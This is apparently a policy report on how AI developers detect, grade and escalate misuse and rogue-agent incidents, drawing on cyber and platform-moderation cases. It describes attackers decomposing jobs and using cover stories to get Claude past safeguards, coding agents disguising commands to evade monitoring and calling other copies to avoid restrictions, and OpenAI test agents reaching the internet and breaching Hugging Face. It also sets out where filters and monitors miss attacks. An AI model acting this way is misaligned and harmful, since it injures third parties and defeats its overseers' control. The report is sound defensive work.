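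AI developers are in Microsoft's position when someone steals a customer's API key. The customer is best placed to know that nobody in its office was working at 4 a.m., or that it has no reason to scan a hospital's network, but it can spot the intruder only if it can see how the key was used. In the extortion case, a simple usage record with an alert might have stopped the intruder from using a stolen key for three weeks. Developers should give every business customer such a record by default and keep it long enough for an investigation. Victims who aren't customers are harder to help because the evidence is in somebody else's private conversation. A developer could still give them technical details, such as the times of the attack and the accounts the intruder entered, without sharing the whole conversation.

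Microsoft notified the victims by text message, email and pop-up, but some of them took the messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. He learned what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it could identify. An AI developer that expects to contact strangers in an emergency needs to give them a way to check that the message is genuine.

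### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In the best-documented case of AI misuse, the developer discovered the misuse through its own monitoring. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

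The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the system split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. In this way they got Claude to do 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

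Anthropic detected the attackers because their activity was sustained. At its peak, the system sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic does not say which measurement triggered the alarm or when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. The attackers had at least enough time to get into several networks and take data. Anthropic mentions no warning from any of the targets.

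During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The known accounts therefore stayed open for at most ten days, and most may have closed much sooner. The bans could not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered, and there were signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams. For those victims, Anthropic's warning was more useful than the ban. Anthropic later improved its automated filters for cyberattacks and began building earlier detection for attacks that run largely without people.

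This is one company's description of its own success, and it doesn't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. But it is a strong reason to judge an account's activity as a whole, because a reviewer who read one request at a time would have seen what looked like a security tester's ordinary work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on monitoring groups of agents together, so that developers can detect coordinated campaigns. If attackers spread their jobs over many accounts, even a complete view of each account may not be enough to detect them.

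### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI has given one of the few public accounts of how quickly an AI company can review alerts. In March 2026 it reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from employees' custom or local setups. The monitor was a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The more severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

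The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an agent that had received hundreds of automated requests for the time began replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to "extreme confusion". It had found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they hadn't reported, but this is a weak test because an agent that fooled both the monitor and its user would appear in neither set of reports.

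These figures cover agents working for OpenAI's own staff, so they don't measure how fast the company catches outside users. Employees' agents are easier to monitor because the company knows who is using them, can ask those people what they meant, and has fewer privacy concerns about reading the full record. Few employees are trying to deceive it, either. Still, if a developer could get warnings about its customers' agents to a human reviewer in 30 minutes, it would have time to act during a three-hour attack. Whether it could do so depends largely on the number of false alarms.

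### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer's model handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but such a filter would be very good. Each day it produces

0.9 × 100 = 90 true alerts and 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, because abuse is rare and even a tiny error rate across millions of legitimate sessions produces many false alerts. If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends, leave and training, the developer would need roughly 370 employees just to read alerts.

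Staged filters are the usual remedy. A cheap filter scans everything, and a slower, more capable model rereads only what the cheap one flagged. Suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and rejects 95% of the false ones. Reviewers can then group what remains by account and read each account's alerts together. If the 100 malicious sessions came from ten attackers, and the remaining false alerts from 250 ordinary customers, the load falls as follows, allowing 15 minutes per account:

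| Method | Malicious | Harmless | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 sessions | about 10,000 sessions | about 1,680 hours |
| Two filters | 81 sessions | about 500 sessions | about 97 hours |
| Two filters, grouped by account | 10 accounts | 250 accounts | 65 hours |

Eight or nine reviewers a day could handle the last row. Grouping alerts by account also puts the worst cases on top, because an account with eight alerts stands out from one with a single alert. This makes sustained activity visible even when no single request looks alarming.

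The drawback is that the two filters together miss 19 of the 100 malicious sessions. These misses probably aren't random, since a cover story that fools a filter once is likely to fool it again. So a team can't assume that an attacker with ten sessions will trigger an alert, as one almost certainly would if the misses were random. Two filters built on similar models may also miss the same attacks, which is a reason to use different models. OpenAI runs several different monitors, including older models, over its agents' work. Grouping does little against someone who uses each stolen account only once, or who asks a single dangerous question about a pathogen and leaves. For the most serious kinds of misuse, one alert should be enough to bring in a person. The system should also update an account's ranking after every alert, because a daily update would come too late for a three-hour attack.

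Spot checks won't reveal much of what the filters miss. In the example, the second filter rejects about 9,500 sessions a day, of which nine are malicious, so a reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 to expect to find one. It's more practical for the developer to have its own testers stage attacks and count how many the filters miss.

Reports from victims and trusted partners should skip this queue. They're likely to be few, and if the British tips are any guide, a much larger share of them will be serious. Even at 50 reports a day, a developer could have a person read every one, since ten minutes each adds up to a little over eight hours of work.

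## How severity is judged and cases are escalated

Once someone believes a warning, they have to decide who else needs to know. Escalation means passing a case to people with more authority, expertise or reach, and a junior analyst at 3 a.m. has good reasons to put it off. Waking a lawyer over a false alarm is embarrassing, and cutting off a paying customer by mistake is worse. A severity level sets who must be told about an incident and how fast the team must act. The analyst still has to judge how serious the case looks, but is then required to notify the people assigned to that level.

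Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in April 2017, a US federal civilian agency must report a possible compromise within an hour of its main response team identifying it. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. If the incident meets the criteria for "High", CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which the agency must then report to Congress within seven days. The agency makes the final decision, so a High rating alone doesn't require a report to Congress. CISA accepts best estimates in the first report and leaves the analysis of causes until the end, since few agencies could explain an attack within an hour.

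### The American score

CISA's rating comes from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which grades an incident on eight factors. Every possible answer has a score, and every factor has a weight. Cyber Policy Portal, a United Nations database of national cyber policies, describes the result as a weighted arithmetic mean between 0 and 100:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

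Here s is the score for a factor and w is its weight. The total puts the incident on one of six levels, which CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* lists as Baseline, Low, Medium, High, Severe and Emergency. A Low incident is unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. A Medium incident may affect them, and a High one probably will. An Emergency incident poses an imminent threat to infrastructure on a wide scale, the stability of the government or American lives.

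Anyone can try the method in US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but they can't reproduce an official score because the demo uses example values that differ from the agency's own configuration. For illustration, suppose that all eight factors have equal weight and that the possible answers to each are evenly spaced from 0 to 100. Suppose also that an AI developer discovers a customer using its coding agent inside a hospital group's network without authorization. The customer has copied staff records, but the hospitals are working normally.

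| Factor | What it measures | Answer in this case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Damage to services | None to services | 14 |
| Observed activity | Progress of the attack, from preparation to effect | Present in the network | 67 |
| Location | How deep in the network the activity is | Ordinary business network | 17 |
| Actor | Who is responsible | Probably criminals | 50 |
| Information impact | Data stolen or destroyed | Private data stolen | 29 |
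| Recoverability | Time and resources needed to recover | Predictable, with extra help | 33 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Effects on other sectors | Moderate | 50 |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim lost all service | Considerable | 80 |

The scores add up to 340, and dividing by eight gives an overall score of 42.5. The figures for actor, dependency and potential impact are guesses; in the real system, CISA's own analysts assess these three. Changing the weights has a fairly small effect. Doubling the weight of functional impact lowers the overall score to 39.3, and doubling that of potential impact raises it to 46.7.

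Missing information matters much more. The demo counts an unanswered question as zero, and US-CERT warns that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered every question. But the developer can see only what the agent did, so it may not know whether the hospitals' services are failing, how long recovery would take or who depends on them. If it leaves functional impact, recoverability, dependency and potential impact blank, the score falls from 42.5 to 20.4, although the attack is the same. A developer that borrows this method should assume a bad answer to any question it can't answer, until somebody rules that out.

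Scoring each incident separately also doesn't reflect the number of victims. If the customer had broken into 30 similar hospital groups, each incident would score 42.5, and so would the average. The American system allows for this because it also covers whether incidents are connected and how to combine them. An AI developer would need to start with that step, because someone can use one account to attack dozens of organizations on the same night.

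This kind of scale barely captures some kinds of misuse. A customer who wants help growing a dangerous virus hasn't touched anyone's network, so location, information impact and recoverability don't apply. The same is true of the millions of images Grok made. The system was built for attacks on computers, so AI developers need a scale of their own. It should be based on how much the model helped, whether the person can still use it, how many people could get hurt and whether anyone could undo the harm.

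### The British categories

Britain's NCSC sorts incidents into six categories, mainly by the size and importance of the victim, without calculating a score. Each category indicates who leads the response.

| Category | Typical case | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, with severe consequences or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating |
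| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | Usually the NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organization, or considerable risk to essential services | Usually the NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organization, or considerable risk to a large one | The NCSC or law enforcement |
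| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organization, or early signs of activity against a large one | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localized | Attack on an individual, or early signs against a smaller organization | Usually local police |

The hospital case would probably fall into category 3, because it puts an essential service at considerable risk even though nothing has stopped working. A tired duty officer could reach that answer in a minute and would know who should take charge. An AI developer could use the same design, with a named role in the last column, such as the head of threat intelligence or the chief executive.

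The weak point is category 5, where early signs of an attack on a large organization get a low grade. That grade is reasonable at first because most early signs come to nothing, but somebody has to grade the case again when more signs arrive.

### The laptop story

A severity grade helps little if the company doesn't know what happened. On October 14, 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, had given the paper a copy of the files. Facebook and Twitter had spent months preparing for a repeat of 2016, when Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic emails, and the FBI had warned them that it might happen again. That morning neither company knew whether the emails were stolen, forged or genuine.

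Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, announced that the company was reducing the story's reach while it waited for outside fact-checkers. A standing rule allowed this temporary step when a post showed signs of being false. It is less clear who gave the order. No fact-checker ever ruled on the story, and the restriction ended after about a week. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Facebook shouldn't have demoted the story and that it no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for a fact-check.

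Twitter went further and blocked the link in tweets and even in private messages. It also locked the Post out of its account until the paper deleted its tweets about the story. Twitter applied its rule against distributing hacked material. Internal messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in December 2022 suggest that Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, was central to the decision and that the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, took no part in it. In the messages, a communications employee struggled to see how the rule applied. A senior lawyer, James Baker, agreed that Twitter needed more facts but thought caution was reasonable in the meantime. Yoel Roth, who led the team that dealt with election manipulation, later told Congress that he had thought Twitter should not block the story.

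Dorsey publicly criticized the unexplained block the same day. On October 15 Gadde announced that Twitter would in future remove hacked material only if the hackers or people working with them had posted it, and would label it in other cases. By the next day users could share the link. The Post's account stayed locked until October 30, because Twitter at first refused to apply the new rule to old tweets. Dorsey later called the block a mistake.

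Twitter escalated this case to senior executives within hours, but its rule depended on whether someone had hacked the files, which nobody could establish in time. Facebook's rule handled uncertainty better because it allowed a milder measure that expired automatically, but it relied on fact-checkers who never delivered a verdict. An AI developer would face a similar problem if a customer used its model to write about a leak of unknown origin during a campaign. Its rules should specify what staff may do while the facts are unclear and when any temporary measure must end, and the person who will have to defend the decision in public should hear about it beforehand.

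### Ireland's health service

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health system, made the opposite mistake. Early on May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted much of its computer network and demanded a ransom. The HSE shut down all its systems to stop the attack from spreading. Hospitals canceled appointments and went back to pen and paper, and the HSE didn't finish restoring its servers until September.

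PwC's independent review for the HSE's board, published in December 2021, traces the attack back eight weeks. On March 18 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On March 31 the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that attackers commonly use, but the HSE had set the software only to monitor, so it blocked nothing. The attackers reached the HSE's servers on May 7 and then several hospitals.

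More warnings followed in the last days before the encryption. One hospital told the HSE about suspicious activity, and HSE staff wrongly concluded that it had started at the hospital. On May 13 the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to May 7. The security team asked the server team to restart the servers, but the HSE did not open an investigation.

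Each group apparently saw a technical fault within its own area, and restarting a server is a sensible response to that. The HSE had no senior official whose job was cybersecurity, so no one person was responsible for putting the warnings together. The signs were clear enough to act on. According to the review, one hospital and the Department of Health, which the criminals also attacked, responded to their own alerts and prevented their systems from being encrypted.

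### OpenAI and Hugging Face

One could blame the HSE's failure on old equipment and a shortage of specialists. OpenAI had plenty of specialists in the summer of 2026 and made a similar mistake. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to, so this was a rogue-agent incident and not misuse. OpenAI has since published a technical report with the dates on which its staff saw something wrong:

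| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later ran the incident response |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
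| July 5 | A crashed server, and evidence that someone had gained administrator control of it | Opened an incident, took the server offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that it had suffered a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
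| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face again |

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Much of the damage happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI learned of its own role only by comparing findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its investigators had seen an attacker take them. The investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

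On July 5 the staff responded as a good security team would to a compromised server: they preserved the evidence, revoked passwords, closed the security hole and told the software's maker about it the next day. But they treated the server as the problem. Another team had seen since late May that the agents were communicating and reaching the internet, and the leaders of the July 5 response did not understand how much that mattered. If they had, they might have asked what the agents would try next. The tests restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

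In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that they "should have". Constantin's headline makes the stronger claim that signals could have prevented the breach, which is plausible but not certain. OpenAI did pause the tests in early July, but this achieved little because the people in charge didn't yet know what they were dealing with. An earlier pause would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate.

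Other developers face the same risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that covers a broad range of incidents, including those the company must report by law. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan has procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause, and OpenAI holds a review afterward "if needed". The public description doesn't specify the severity levels, who can stop a model or how soon.

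The company had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into its own company's server could fall under either plan or both. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

After July, OpenAI began adding a protocol for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The protocol will require escalation for certain behaviors, including trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission and getting past another company's security. It will also specify which teams must respond, who can pause or isolate a system, who coordinates notice to affected outsiders and who approves a restart. Restart approval matters a great deal, given how quickly the tests resumed on July 7.

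The most concrete change is a 30-minute limit for checking the most severe alerts. Monitors that read the models' reasoning now page staff about these cases at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish in that time that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

Under the 30-minute rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the test run, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. They could not have dismissed the June alert as a false alarm, because the scan they were looking at was real. But OpenAI announced the rule for its reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. The rule should apply to any alert about a model crossing a boundary, whatever software raised it.

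OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors it described in March covered its coding agents but did not run on these tests. A warning also reached people in time in June, two weeks before the breach.

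### Criteria for international cases

Some incidents are too large or too widespread for one company or country to handle. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The three possible outcomes are "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

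The criteria form a flowchart. The assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the law excludes the subject, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of event then trigger immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of its model. For everything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them as a group. The assessor also considers the type and severity of the harm, whether containing it requires several countries, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

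Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude triggered immediate escalation. An exposed database holding 1.5 million access tokens had caused little harm when researchers found it, but it rated an alert as a near miss. The Grok images, which reached about 6,700 an hour, were harder to rate because a single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed to escalate. The case was escalated only because the criteria allow incidents to be counted together.

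From these trials, Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why existing rules miss incidents:

- **Waiting for harm.** California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if they lead to death, injury or property damage. The developer may notice the theft but never learn what the thieves did next.
- **Counting incidents one at a time.** Many small harms with the same cause may never reach a threshold separately. European financial rules already require banks to add related computer incidents together.
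- **Tests that nobody can apply.** A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether an event violated fundamental rights, which is one of the triggers in the EU's AI Act.
- **Looking for a single event.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A problem like this has no start date, so Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises unusually, as banks do with fraud losses.

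The trial was small, and the team that designed the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. Even the fixed triggers need interpretation. "Loss of developer control" could apply from when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, or only from their break-in at Hugging Face six weeks later. A company that chose the narrower reading would have escalated too late.

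One of the discarded cases also shows the risk of using these criteria inside a company. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case doesn't meet the criteria because the model wasn't a cause of the attack. Excluding it may be right when deciding whether governments should coordinate, but a developer needs a separate trigger for threats to someone's life.

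### Fixed triggers or discretion

The argument for fixed triggers is that people under pressure find reasons to wait. The HSE's staff thought a restart was reasonable, and OpenAI's staff thought the same about letting a test finish. A fixed trigger also protects the junior employee who escalates a case, and lets outsiders check later whether the company followed its own rule. Public health has relied on fixed triggers for years. The World Health Organization's rules, for example, require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

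Some people favor discretion because rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Twitter, for example, applied its rule on hacked material to files that nobody could show were hacked. People also learn to ignore a trigger that goes off too often, or to give incidents a lower grade so that they don't have to stay up to handle them.

How much discretion makes sense depends partly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a pause costs C, and a real incident would cause an extra L in damage without the pause. If p is the probability that the alert is real, pausing is worth it when

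p × L > C, or p > C / L.

As an invented example, suppose pausing an internal test wastes $20,000 of computing time and could avert $10 million of damage. The staff should then pause whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. If the activity belongs to a hospital that would lose $500,000 from a wrongful suspension, the threshold rises to 5%. The damage a pause could avert is hard to estimate in the middle of the night, but the example shows why a strict 30-minute rule suits a developer's own experiments better than its customers' work.

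Telling a colleague is far less disruptive than suspending anyone, so developers can set fixed triggers for escalation even where they leave the remedy to judgment. An analyst who sees an agent cross a security boundary, or a customer getting real help with a weapon, should have to call a named senior person at once, who can then decide what to do. Political cases need the same rule, but the call should go to someone who can weigh a public dispute as well as a technical one.

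Developers also need a rule for cases they decide not to escalate. On June 27, OpenAI's responders looked into an alert, understood part of it and moved on. A developer could require anyone who closes such a case to write down why and to name a colleague from another team who will review it within a day. A later alert about the same model or system should reopen the case at a higher grade. Under that rule, the people responding to the July 5 server crash would also have received the June alert and, if the team that watched the agents in May had filed a report, that report too.

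## Emergency measures and who may order them

Executives can only order emergency measures that already exist, because engineers can't safely redesign a news feed or a model's safeguards in the middle of an attack. A break-glass measure is an emergency restriction that a company designs and tests in advance and switches on only in a crisis. Facebook prepared 63 of them for the 2020 US election, and leaks and a congressional inquiry have revealed an unusual amount about how the company used them.

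### Facebook's 63 measures

The most detailed account is a 122-page draft by staff of the US House Select Committee (2023) that investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The committee never published the draft. Hendrix (2023) explains in *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report* that it became public through the Washington Post.

Samidh Chakrabarti's civic integrity team designed the measures under Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity. Mark Zuckerberg and other executives were skeptical at first but later changed their minds. Facebook's public policy staff, who dealt with governments, had final approval over the team's work. Many of the measures slowed the company's growth, and Facebook delayed or weakened some of them before the vote.

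Most of the emergency measures made existing processes more aggressive, according to an internal note quoted in *Internal Alarm, Public Shrugs* (Mac and Frenkel, 2021). One example is demotion, showing a post to fewer people without removing it. Under the emergency setting, Facebook demoted a post by 5% if its software estimated a 5% chance that the post broke the rules, and by more if the estimate was higher. Facebook also limited how many people a member could invite to a group each day, first to 100 and then, after the election, to 30, as the US radio network NPR reported in *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021).

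Engineers introduced several measures in steps. The demotion of likely hate speech started at 25% strength on October 20, doubled two days later and reached full strength on October 28. The gradual increase gave staff a chance to notice side effects. The table shows six of the measures over the course of the crisis.

| Measure | On | Off | After the attack on January 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending political groups | October 20 | Never | Still on |
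| Demote posts in proportion to the chance that they incite violence | October 26 | December 3 | Restored January 6 or 7 |
| Freeze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech and incitement | October | December 1 | Restored January 6 |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | November 5 | November 30 | Restored January 6, for a false claim about who was behind the riot |
| Demote people who repeatedly post misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | Restored January 14 |
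| Favor news from publishers with high quality scores | November 7 | December 10 | Restored January 13 |

### The December rollback

By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. The company set December 8 as its target for lifting the restrictions and eventually lifted at least 34 of the 63. An internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives a lower figure, as many as 22, perhaps because it covered only some of the restrictions.

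Rosen later defended the decision. He wrote that Facebook had waited more than a month after news organizations called the election, then turned some measures off gradually as the warning signs faded, and kept many others through Inauguration Day. He called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how the company had handled one of its many precautions. Facebook also told NPR that the measures were blunt and affected many harmless posts, so they suited only emergencies.

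Emergency measures should eventually end, but Facebook was watching the wrong signs. Its figures counted individual posts that broke the rules, while the danger came from a movement called Stop the Steal, which falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won. Facebook had removed the first Stop the Steal group on November 5, after it gained more than 360,000 members in about 22 hours. By the end of November there were 321 such groups, and the company had acted against 43. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the problem. According to his written feedback, Rosen refused because even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action". Facebook was breaking up Chakrabarti's team at about the same time.

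During the rollback, Facebook staff switched off three measures too early by mistake, including one that stopped groups from changing their names to slogans that denied the election result. They noticed but decided not to switch them back on, because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and fixing it wasn't "worth the risk". Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until the Senate runoffs in Georgia on January 5. The company declined, saying the measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm its normal systems.

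There was also a dispute over the restrictions' effects. In February 2021 Facebook's growth team urgently asked for all the emergency limits on groups to be lifted. An internal assessment found that lower invitation limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of groups active each day by 1% to 2%, with no statistically significant effect on the harms that mattered most. But it also noted that the limit had slowed 400 people in the original Stop the Steal group on November 4 and 250 the next day. Such effects on a few dangerous groups can easily be hidden in an average over millions of ordinary ones.

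### January 6

Facebook had enough staff on January 6. Its elections center was already running, and Brian Fishman, who led its policy on dangerous organizations, had asked the day before for a crisis team drawn from several departments. On the morning of the 6th, employees opened a spreadsheet to track the measures in force. User reports of incitement rose to about seven times the previous week's hourly level, according to ABC News' *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

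Rioters entered the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Eastern time. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) reports that managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day. The committee's draft gives the dates of the restorations but not the times. The best indication of the time is a public statement, *Our Response to the Violence in Washington* (Rosen and Bickert, 2021), which Facebook posted at 4 p.m. Pacific time (7 p.m. Eastern). It announced that "today" the company was making group administrators review more posts, disabling comments in groups where hate speech or incitement was rising, and using AI to demote posts that probably broke its rules. Facebook therefore took up to five hours from the breach to announce restrictions, some of which it had switched off a month earlier. It restored others a week later.

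Some of the delay was technical. Mac and Frenkel report that the block on changing group names, one of the three measures staff had accidentally dropped in December, did not fully work on January 6 because of last-minute glitches. A measure that worked in November may fail in January if nobody has tested it since.

Part of the problem was that staff had to make judgments, which take time even when the tool is ready. They built a filter to demote the false claim that Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home. They decided that "he signed the Insurrection Act" was misinformation but that predictions he would sign it weren't. They also had to exclude phrases such as "MAGA losers" so that the filters wouldn't catch people criticizing the rioters.

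A third cause was that only two people at Twitter, chief executive Jack Dorsey and head of legal and policy Vijaya Gadde, could approve action against Trump's account. Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, by three former committee investigators, reports that people who wanted bolder action, including Facebook's emergency measures, met more resistance for political reasons than for openly financial ones. The investigators had expected to find companies protecting their profits. An AI developer should expect similar hesitation when the suspected abuser is a government or a political campaign.

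### Whether the measures reduced misinformation

In a November 2020 note, a Facebook data scientist guessed that the emergency measures had at least halved the amount of rule-breaking content. The note also mentioned "collateral damage" to harmless posts and resentment among Republican users. The data scientist gave no method for the guess. Later research supports an effect in the same direction but can't establish its size.

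Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used data from Meta on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. They classed a source as untrustworthy if the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check gave it a mixed or low score for accuracy. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period from Election Day 2020 to March 8, 2021. The study was observational and had no comparison group of users who kept the normal feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may also have affected the estimate. The study period also doesn't match the dates of the measures well, because the measure that favored high-quality news was off between December 10 and January 13, though other measures stayed on.

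They did the work because of an experiment that Guess and colleagues published in Science in 2023. From late September to late December 2020, the experiment randomly gave some users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual ranking. Users with the ranked feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content. But Facebook made emergency changes to the ranked feed partway through the experiment. If those changes had reduced untrustworthy content by 24% throughout, the normal ranked feed would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological one (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This is a rough upper limit on the correction, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment.

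Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the experiment's independent observer, confirmed that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions but agreed that the results applied only to the feed as it was at the time.

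A larger study followed roughly a billion posts that American adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, focused on posts with 100 or more shares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated false. They compared periods when many emergency measures were on with periods when few were:

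| Period | Emergency measures | Average shares of a false post |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8 | Few | 770 |
| October 9 to December 9 | Many | 495 |
| December 10 to 31 | Few | 572 |
| January 1 to February 1 | Many | 534 |

The average fell by 36% when Facebook introduced the measures, rose by 16% when it lifted them and fell by 7% when it reinstated them. One would expect this pattern if the measures worked. However, the number of widely shared false posts had been declining since July, well before the first date in the table. Some of the fall must have another cause, possibly changes that Facebook never disclosed. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them, even though some of their coauthors were Meta employees. David Lazer, one of the academics, told Northeastern Global News that the effects were "pretty dramatic" but that nobody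 could say which of the many measures had mattered. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which looked only at the boost for credible news, found very little effect.

An AI developer could learn more from its own emergencies by logging the minute each measure starts and stops and, where it's safe, applying a measure to some customers before others. Twitter's figures show how useful such records are. Twitter put warning screens on 456 tweets around the election, about 45% of them within an hour of posting, and half of all views came after the warning. In election week, when the most staff were working on these cases, the share rose to more than 80%.

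### What a national CERT can order

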